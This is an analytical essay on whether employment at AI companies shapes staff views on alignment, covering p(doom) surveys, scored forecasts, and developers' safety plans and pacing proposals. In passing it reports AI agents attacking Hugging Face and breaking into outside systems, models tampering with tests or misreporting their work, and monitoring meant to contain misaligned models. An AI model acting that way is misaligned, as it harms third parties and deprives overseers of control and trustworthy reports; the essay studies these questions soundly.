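The drug trial comparison works fairly well for claims about today's models, since outsiders with access can check many of those claims. The main difficulty is getting access. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data researchers need to study their products.

The comparison is much weaker for superintelligence. A drug trial has patients who recover or don't, and a control group to compare them with. No one can yet check a company's claim that a superintelligence is aligned against what the system later did. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how wrong claims by people with a stake tend to be, and the people making the claims cannot learn from their errors. Babcock and colleagues thought that litigants could discover their own bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than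 they expected, and that even then many would blame the judges.

The result a sponsor wants is also less obvious in alignment research than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI company may gain from sounding either confident or worried. Researchers studying sponsored findings would have to decide in advance which ones count as favourable, and reasonable people could disagree about how to classify "unsolved, but increasingly solvable".

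Because their own lives are at risk, staff at AI companies have a stronger reason to be accurate than a student predicting a judge's award. But rewarding accuracy did not remove the bias in the lawsuit experiments, and the reward for being right about superintelligence is far more distant than their salaries and shares.

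## Surveys and scored forecasts compared by employer

To test whether views on alignment vary by employer, researchers can ask many people the same question and group the answers by workplace. They usually ask for an extinction estimate, the probability a person gives that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity (often called p(doom)). This is only a rough substitute for a view on alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is going badly may still give a low estimate because they expect governments to step in, and someone who thinks it is going well may give a high one because they fear what people will do with an obedient superintelligence.

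### MIRI and OpenAI in 2021

One of the smallest surveys shows a very wide gap between employers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from 44 of them. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems failed to do what their deployers intended. The mean answer was about 0.80 among respondents from MIRI and about 0.21 among those from OpenAI.

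The MIRI and OpenAI averages each come from very few people. Only 27 respondents named an employer, and five of those worked at MIRI. The other 22 came from OpenAI, two university institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy, and nobody named DeepMind. One unusual respondent can move a five-person average by up to 0.2, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.6. But the 17 people who gave no employer could change both averages if some worked at MIRI or OpenAI.

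Most of the gap between OpenAI and MIRI reflects how far MIRI's staff were from the rest of the field, rather than a divide between company staff and everyone else. The 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI's staff, averaged 0.28, which is far closer to OpenAI's figure than to MIRI's.

MIRI's staff had an interest in a high estimate, because their donors give money to avert a catastrophe, and OpenAI's staff had an interest in a low one. But selection could produce the same gap. People who thought alignment nearly hopeless probably seldom applied to OpenAI, and MIRI had little reason to hire people who thought it easy. Bensinger also sent the survey to people who had recently left OpenAI. If the most worried staff had left, the OpenAI mean would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

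Bensinger acknowledged that his own job might have affected the results. Respondents who knew that he considered the risk high might have shifted their answers towards his. His colleagues made up about 15% of the people he wrote to and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they don't seem to have been much more likely to reply than others. Leaving them out lowers the overall mean from 0.40 to about 0.35.

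One result fell short of his prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI and three similar organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent, drastic harm from unsolved technical safety problems. On a similar question, only 11 of 19 (58%) did, and he published the comparison.

### Named and anonymous estimates

Readers noticed that the estimates in Bensinger's survey were higher than most that individuals had published under their own names. Bensinger suggested that people might give lower numbers in public because they sound like sober scientists if they call a danger unlikely but worth worrying about, and like cranks if they call it likely. He also suggested that they might fear causing a panic or being accused of causing one. One reader had noticed unintentionally giving unusually low odds of powerful AI arriving within ten years when talking to people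 who might find high odds off-putting.

Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. In one, 75 people working on similar questions gave a mean probability of 0.23 and a median of 0.10 for any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse. That question was broader than Bensinger's, so the answers should have been higher. But only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The survey also offered 14 possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

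Staff at frontier developers have their employer's reputation to consider as well as their own. This would fit Coxon's complaint, reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Yet some current staff give high numbers in public. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His figure is a minimum, so his private estimate could be much higher.

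Outside critics may feel pressure in the opposite direction, because a low estimate could be embarrassing in an organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe. Another reader of Bensinger's survey, who expected to do more work related to AI, admitted that higher estimates made that work seem more important.

A researcher could measure these pressures by asking a random half of a company's staff for anonymous estimates and the other half for signed ones, then doing the same at a campaign group. Neither Bensinger's survey nor the larger, later ones were designed for this.

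### Safety researchers, academics and industry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sorted people by the kind of work they do. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors of papers at a leading conference, and 111 responded. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for five of the nine statements, in shortened form:

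| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

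People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, as one would expect if commercial interests shaped their answers. But they were also less inclined to say that safety work wastes time, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Neither difference means much, because the averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers. The gap of 0.30 on catastrophic risks is smaller than its standard error of about 0.36, so chance could easily have produced it.

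The safety researchers differ from the other respondents by more than chance can explain, even though there were only seven of them. Most came from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged, and people seldom apply for such a fellowship unless they already think the risk is serious. They also knew more about AI safety. Of all the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field found that the least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas, and he recommends explaining the concepts better. That might help, but people who find a danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

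The grouping also makes company claims harder to judge because it puts people with different interests in the same category. A safety researcher at Anthropic and one at a small nonprofit would both count as safety researchers. An engineer at a frontier developer would count as industry, along with someone who builds recommendation software for a shop.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Two much larger surveys seem to disagree about how worried AI researchers are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had published AI papers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers.

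AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks authors at leading AI venues for a probability instead. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it asked 1,321 of them for the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes these figures for comparison with its own. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

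The results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably will not happen, but may be nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation and so name that as their main worry. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance, three might name it as their main worry and 97 might name something else. An open question shows what people think of first, so it will miss dangers they take seriously but rank second. Asking for a probability has the opposite fault, because people who would never have raised the subject still give a number.

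The 3.4% also leaves out some closely related answers. O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, which accounted for 4.0% of answers. Adding their categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%, since some answers may have fallen into several categories. That would be the largest category unless misuse, malicious use, overuse and uncritical use were also combined, which together came up in nearly 25% of answers.

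Both surveys found little difference between academia and industry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share naming existential risk was consistent across the two. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of at least 5% for both groups in 2023. This is some evidence against the idea that working for a company makes AI researchers in general less worried. The similarity also comes up in arguments about whether companies play up the danger as marketing, since researchers with no product to sell report it too.

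Neither comparison isolates staff at frontier developers. In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 126 people, or 3.4% of those who gave written answers, expressed this worry. Some 23% of the sample worked in industry or the public sector, so if worry was equally common in every sector, about 29 of the 126 worked in those two. Few of them can have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The survey therefore would not detect whether staff at those companies were twice as worried as academics or half as worried.

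O'Donovan and colleagues found some differences between sectors. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of people in universities and research organisations. An interest in the industry's reputation would explain both findings. But 7% of researchers in firms named hype, against 4% of the others, which doesn't fit that explanation because hype reflects badly on the industry.

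AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That survey and O'Donovan's came well before the break-ins of summer 2026, so researchers' views may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, though, and a researcher could hold it while still putting the chance of extinction at 5%.

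### Non-response, framing and funding

Most people don't answer surveys, and those who do may be unusual. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% responded. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors and report a 7.6% response rate, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts gives a rate of 4% for the same survey, which matches the number of usable responses.

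AI Impacts took more precautions. It paid respondents, sent many reminders and told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". Around 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Estimates from people who have barely considered a subject are weak evidence about the actual risk, but they do show that the worry extends beyond a small group of enthusiasts.

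O'Donovan and colleagues object more to the framing. They think asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they still disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The survey's answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. AI Impacts assigned its extinction questions at random. People asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general gave a median of 5%, while people asked about the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI gave 10%. Failure of control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The median for the control question, which is the closest to alignment, was therefore at least twice what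 a consistent group would have given.

Other wording can greatly lower the estimates. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that nobody seems to have repeated the finding, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who have not. Even so, a difference of a few percentage points between two employers would be tiny compared with the effect a change of wording can have, so surveys with different questions are close to worthless for comparing employers.

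Some critics also suspect AI Impacts of seeking results that please funders who worry about extinction. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to bend the results, and that much of it goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The first point is weak. Funding may be easy to find because the project asks about a danger funders already care about, and they would then influence the choice of question rather than the answers, much as the tobacco companies' research council did.

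O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London also had preferences. They criticise AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and they call for more public participation in decisions about AI. A low figure for existential risk supports both positions. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. The researchers on both projects published their question wording and methods, so readers can at least see where a preference might have affected the results.

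### People who already worry about AI

AI safety specialists give much higher estimates in surveys. In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

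That median is five times AI Impacts' figure. Specialists may know things that other researchers don't, but people who think the risk is negligible rarely work on it or get invited to such a meeting. Some readers complained that the organisers had invited people mainly from one school of thought within AI safety. The organisers accepted that the group was selected for concern about existential risk. They did not break down the estimates by employer, so the results can't show whether company staff at the summit were more hopeful than the other participants.

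Self-selection can produce high risk estimates even among people without expertise. Before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the audience gave a mean extinction estimate of 50.5%, higher than that of the safety leaders and about three times that of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The questions were worded slightly differently, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who chose to attend.

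Even large expert panels contain few people from the companies whose claims are in dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgements from 272 experts, of whom nine worked at frontier AI companies and 102 at universities. With only nine respondents, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. To compare employers properly, researchers would need perhaps a few hundred responses from frontier company staff, and the companies would probably have to help collect them.

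### Forecasts that events have tested

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be scored against outcomes, unlike estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, an expert panel that forecasts the progress and effects of AI. It reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, but all four groups expected far less than the leaders of AI companies were publicly predicting.

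Company leaders' forecasts differed from everyone else's, including those of other people in the industry. Incentives could explain this, because leaders have to raise enormous sums and investors want to hear about rapid progress. The difference could also come from inside information, since leaders see models before their release, or from selection, since people who expect rapid progress are the most likely to found an AI company. A listener at the time might reasonably have trusted the panel, whose members had less to gain from predicting rapid progress.

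In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had been more bullish than most, so he had some interest in this conclusion.

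The scoring illustrates that a person's interest in a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Company leaders had an obvious financial reason to predict rapid progress, and they were nearly right. The scoring is weaker evidence that they are good forecasters in general, because measures of AI progress, such as company revenue and test scores, tend to rise together when AI advances quickly. Someone who always predicted rapid progress would have done well on most of the questions. Leaders can also help make their forecasts come true by spending more on computing power.

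Todd scored claims about capabilities, not alignment. A leader could predict exactly how good the next model will be at mathematics without knowing whether it will do what its developers intend. If anything, the results make alignment more urgent, because capabilities that arrive sooner than expected leave less time to solve it.

Forecasters could extend this kind of scoring to alignment in current models. Company staff, academics and outside critics could each predict how often next year's models will tamper with tests or misreport their work. An organisation independent of all three groups would then test the models using a fixed procedure. After a few rounds, comparing the forecasts with the results could show whether each group tends to overestimate or underestimate this behaviour, and by how much.

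## Why frontier developers' plans assume alignment can be solved in time

Frontier developers publish strategies as well as forecasts, and a strategy is harder to abandon. A company trying to build superintelligence needs a reason to think the attempt won't end in disaster. The published reasons differ in detail but mostly share three premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this company does.
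2. The outcome will be better with a careful developer at the frontier than with only careless ones there.
3. Researchers can solve alignment before anyone needs the solution, partly by having AI do the research.

A developer can justify joining the race without believing that alignment will probably be solved in time, as long as it believes that joining raises the chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10% if a careful company stays out. If the company joins, everyone has less time, but its research and example more than make up for this, and the chance rises to 15%. Joining is then better than staying out, even though the company thinks failure is 85% likely. If alignment can't be solved in time whatever anyone does, however, both figures are zero and joining only brings the failure forward.

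A pessimistic company does need to be very sure that nobody can stop the race, though. If it can raise the chance of success from 10% to 15%, but an international halt would raise it to 60%, the company should campaign for the halt. Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely, and he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Critics usually focus on the optimism about alignment, but developers have just as much interest in believing that a halt is impossible.

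### What happens to each plan if alignment is too hard

Anthropic's original plan allowed for the possibility that alignment could not be solved. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company treated the difficulty of alignment as unknown and described three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, alignment takes a major scientific effort but is achievable. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect the evidence for this and warn others.

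In 2023 Anthropic claimed that working on frontier models was a good way to find out whether alignment was solvable, not that it was solvable. The company acknowledged that signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot. A company in the pessimistic case could therefore believe for years that it was in the intermediate one.

OpenAI's plan relied more heavily on AI to do alignment research. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed training models on human feedback, then training models to help people evaluate other models, and finally training models to do alignment research. The model would only need to be about as good as people at this research, as in the plan Leike favours today. A year later, OpenAI gave itself four years to reach that goal.

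Leike and his colleagues named the plan's main weakness, which is that the least capable model useful for alignment research may already be too dangerous to trust. OpenAI would then have a powerful model that it couldn't rely on to solve alignment, and the published plan offered no alternative. The plan is also convenient for a company, since building a good automated researcher and building a good product require much of the same work. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is hard to check because the solution is supposed to come from a model that doesn't exist yet.

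*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out two lines of defence. The first is to try to train an aligned model, with AI helping people judge its work. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access in case the training fails. The researchers assumed that capabilities would grow without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test safeguards on slightly weaker models first. If the training fails, monitoring might contain a model roughly as capable as its overseers, but it is much less likely to contain a superintelligence. The paper is a technical research agenda, and it leaves open what Google would do if both defences failed.

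### The race to the top

Amodei calls his argument for having a careful developer at the frontier the race to the top. He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), one of his earlier examples was the first Claude model, which Anthropic delayed by about six months.

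In the October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei argues that a developer's pull on rivals is "hugely more effective" when it is at the front of the field. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei regarded the deals for computing power as ordinary business and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly safety choices he listed.

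Amodei admits that a company at the front has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, particularly if, as he believes, Anthropic's best practices are "still woefully inadequate". Raising rivals to Anthropic's standard prevents a disaster only if that standard is high enough. The race to the top therefore depends on alignment being solvable by roughly the methods Anthropic uses, and evidence that rivals copy Anthropic can't show that it is.

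### The scaling policy without a unilateral stop

Anthropic's earlier scaling policies set capability thresholds and specified which safeguards had to be in place before the company trained or released models beyond them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide measures] unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

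One threshold is AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. At that point, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself promises to log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports with outside review. But it says it can't "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". This seems inconsistent with the idea that a developer must claim alignment will be solved.

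Anthropic does still commit to delaying development in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

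Outside these two cases, bad news about alignment doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI looks impossible isn't in the policy, and he doesn't say what finding would trigger it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains that the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, which he saw no plausible way to achieve in time without pausing, potentially for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models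 fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

This is unusually direct testimony about an incentive effect inside a frontier developer. It is partly a statement against interest, since it gives readers a reason to doubt Anthropic's past risk assessments, but it also supports Karnofsky's case for the change he wanted. The mechanism is plausible regardless of who describes it, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also notes that the old arrangement could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

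Karnofsky argues that one company stopping alone wouldn't help. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and the public would see it as a false alarm, because there may be a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe and nobody can show that they are dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on alignment being solvable. He sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risks very well, but also a real chance that their understanding will stay "deeply limited" and they will have to guess.

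Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the abandoned commitments included a promise not to proceed if that would be dangerous. The timing looks bad, since Anthropic dropped the commitment when it was close to having to act on it. Karnofsky replies that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. I think the timing fits both accounts, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

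Karnofsky also predicted that honesty would be easier once it no longer triggered a pause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model on its own did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction, but AI progress had sped up a lot since February, so the company might have made the same admission under the old policy.

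### What safety teams need to be true

Safety teams compete for staff and computing power with teams whose work brings in money. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A bigger safety budget is much easier to defend if it might raise the chance of success from 30% to 40% than if it might raise it from 1% to 1.1% or from 98% to 98.5%.

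Karnofsky describes something like this happening at Anthropic, although his examples are about security and misuse. One goal, to stop users from tricking models into helping with biological and chemical weapons, was difficult but proved achievable, and people across the company contributed. But the protections required at the next thresholds seemed out of reach, and the urgency disappeared. Staff felt they could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make small improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon.

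He concluded that public goals work best if they are ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic now sets its goals that way and grades itself on them. This is sensible management, but a company that chooses goals it can probably meet will usually be able to report that it met them. Readers may take such reports as evidence that alignment is on track, even though the goals never included the hardest parts, because nobody knew how to achieve them.

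An alarming finding may well bring a safety team more staff than a reassuring one. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. A team has more to lose by concluding that its work is hopeless, though researchers who reach that conclusion may leave regardless of the budget.

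### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He worried that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination between companies in democracies, and then coordination between governments worldwide.

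Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Now, he argues, an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He still assumes in the essay that alignment can be solved in time, but he revises how long that will take, to a period still short enough for Anthropic to carry on.

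The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees about this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the research. It argues that the United States' lead over China isn't long enough for that, so an international deal is probably necessary. The project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

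In his second essay, in November, Amodei added concrete measures to the argument. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the initial text-prediction stage) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

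Lifland estimates how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities:

| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

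A six-week delay amounts to only a few days because research and development continue during it. The project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, and all these figures are very uncertain. The last row is also based on the generous assumptions that the delay starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

Amodei's "very substantial" and the estimate of 2–3 days could both be right, because he compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the AI Futures Project estimates how much later dangerous AI arrives. Neither measures how much alignment work Anthropic gets done in the six weeks, which was the stated purpose. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate suits its argument, but it also calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible". Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much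 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finding the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes for illustration that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

It is unclear how far the announcement counts as a costly signal. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). A delay that seriously damaged the business would probably have made them fall. But the shares had dipped below their offering price the week before and may have been recovering, and investors may have liked some other part of the essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised a different problem after some earlier, temporary slowdowns, telling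 Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further in one respect. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also say that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to keep humans in control. According to Constantin (2026),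 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested yardstick is how well a model predicts text. This measures capability and doesn't depend on anyone's view of alignment.

These proposals weaken the thesis that developers must claim alignment is solvable. The heads of OpenAI have said in public that superintelligence may be something nobody should build, and OpenAI is still in business. But the proposals would do little harm to OpenAI's existing business. Altman and Brockman want the limits to apply to every frontier developer and to loosen as confidence in safety grows, and OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". My revised thesis is that a developer can be pessimistic about superintelligence as long as it can say that the next model will be safe enough to build. Anthropic's pause on releases is a better test of this thesis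 because it keeps finished products from paying customers.

### Whether the belief or the strategy came first

Mowshowitz says that Amodei "has to take [the] position" that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify the race to the top. He grants that the view has some truth in it, because developers can certainly make the risks much worse by being careless, and safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems.

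Amodei describes the opposite order. He says he was unsure whether to work on AI, came to think that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and helped found Anthropic because of that view. This account can be checked against his early writings. Even if it is right, it answers only part of the criticism, because someone can form a belief honestly and then find it much harder to give up once a trillion-dollar company depends on it.

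People may also have chosen strategies that fit beliefs they already held. Among people who worried about AI in 2020, those who thought alignment was tractable had a reason to start an AI company, and those who thought it nearly hopeless had a reason to campaign against one.

One piece of evidence is which premises developers revise after bad news. During 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments, its models broke into outside systems, and Amodei came to support slowing down. Yet in November he still wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. This would be expected if he held this belief because Anthropic's strategy depends on it, but also if the incidents were caused by lax security and fixable training faults, as Anthropic says, since those are reasons for more care and time rather than despair.

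A better test would be for each company to publish, before training its next model, its probability that alignment will be solved in time, and which results would lower that probability and by how much. For example, it could say what it would conclude if a model still misled its overseers after the best available training, or if two successive generations showed no improvement. Critics could publish the results that would make them more hopeful. If a company got a result it had said would lower its probability but kept the probability the same, the critics' interpretation would become much more likely. If it lowered the probability and gave up something significant to change its plans, that would be good evidence that its beliefs were guiding its strategy.

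## OpenAI's four-year Superalignment goal and what became of it

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", meaning by mid-2027 (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). It also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Ten months later, both had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

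### The plan and the standard for success

OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. The Superalignment team adopted the company's 2022 plan to have AI do the alignment research, starting with a roughly human-level automated researcher. Many copies of it would figure out how to align a somewhat stronger successor, which would do the same for the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

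Leike explained the appeal of automating alignment research in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview by Daniel Filan. If AI did 99% of the tasks, the same staff could produce about 100 times as much research, and at 99.9% they could produce 1,000 times as much. In *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said the team's job was to make the model trustworthy enough that people could rely on its research. The team did not plan to make the model clever enough to do the research, since Leike expected that to happen anyway.

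The plan had three parts:

- **Training:** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks they can't.
- **Validation:** automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of it inside the model.
- **Stress tests:** the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

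Leike also had a way to measure whether an AI assistant was reporting the problems it could detect. Researchers plant flaws in pieces of work, such as bugs in programs. They train one version of a model to tell flawed work from sound work, then have another version write critiques. If the first version detects 90% of the flaws and the critiques mention only 60% (invented figures), a third of the flaws the model can detect go unreported. Filan worried that such a system could learn to raise problems that merely sound convincing to people. Leike agreed that this was a key difficulty and wanted to test how often it happened.

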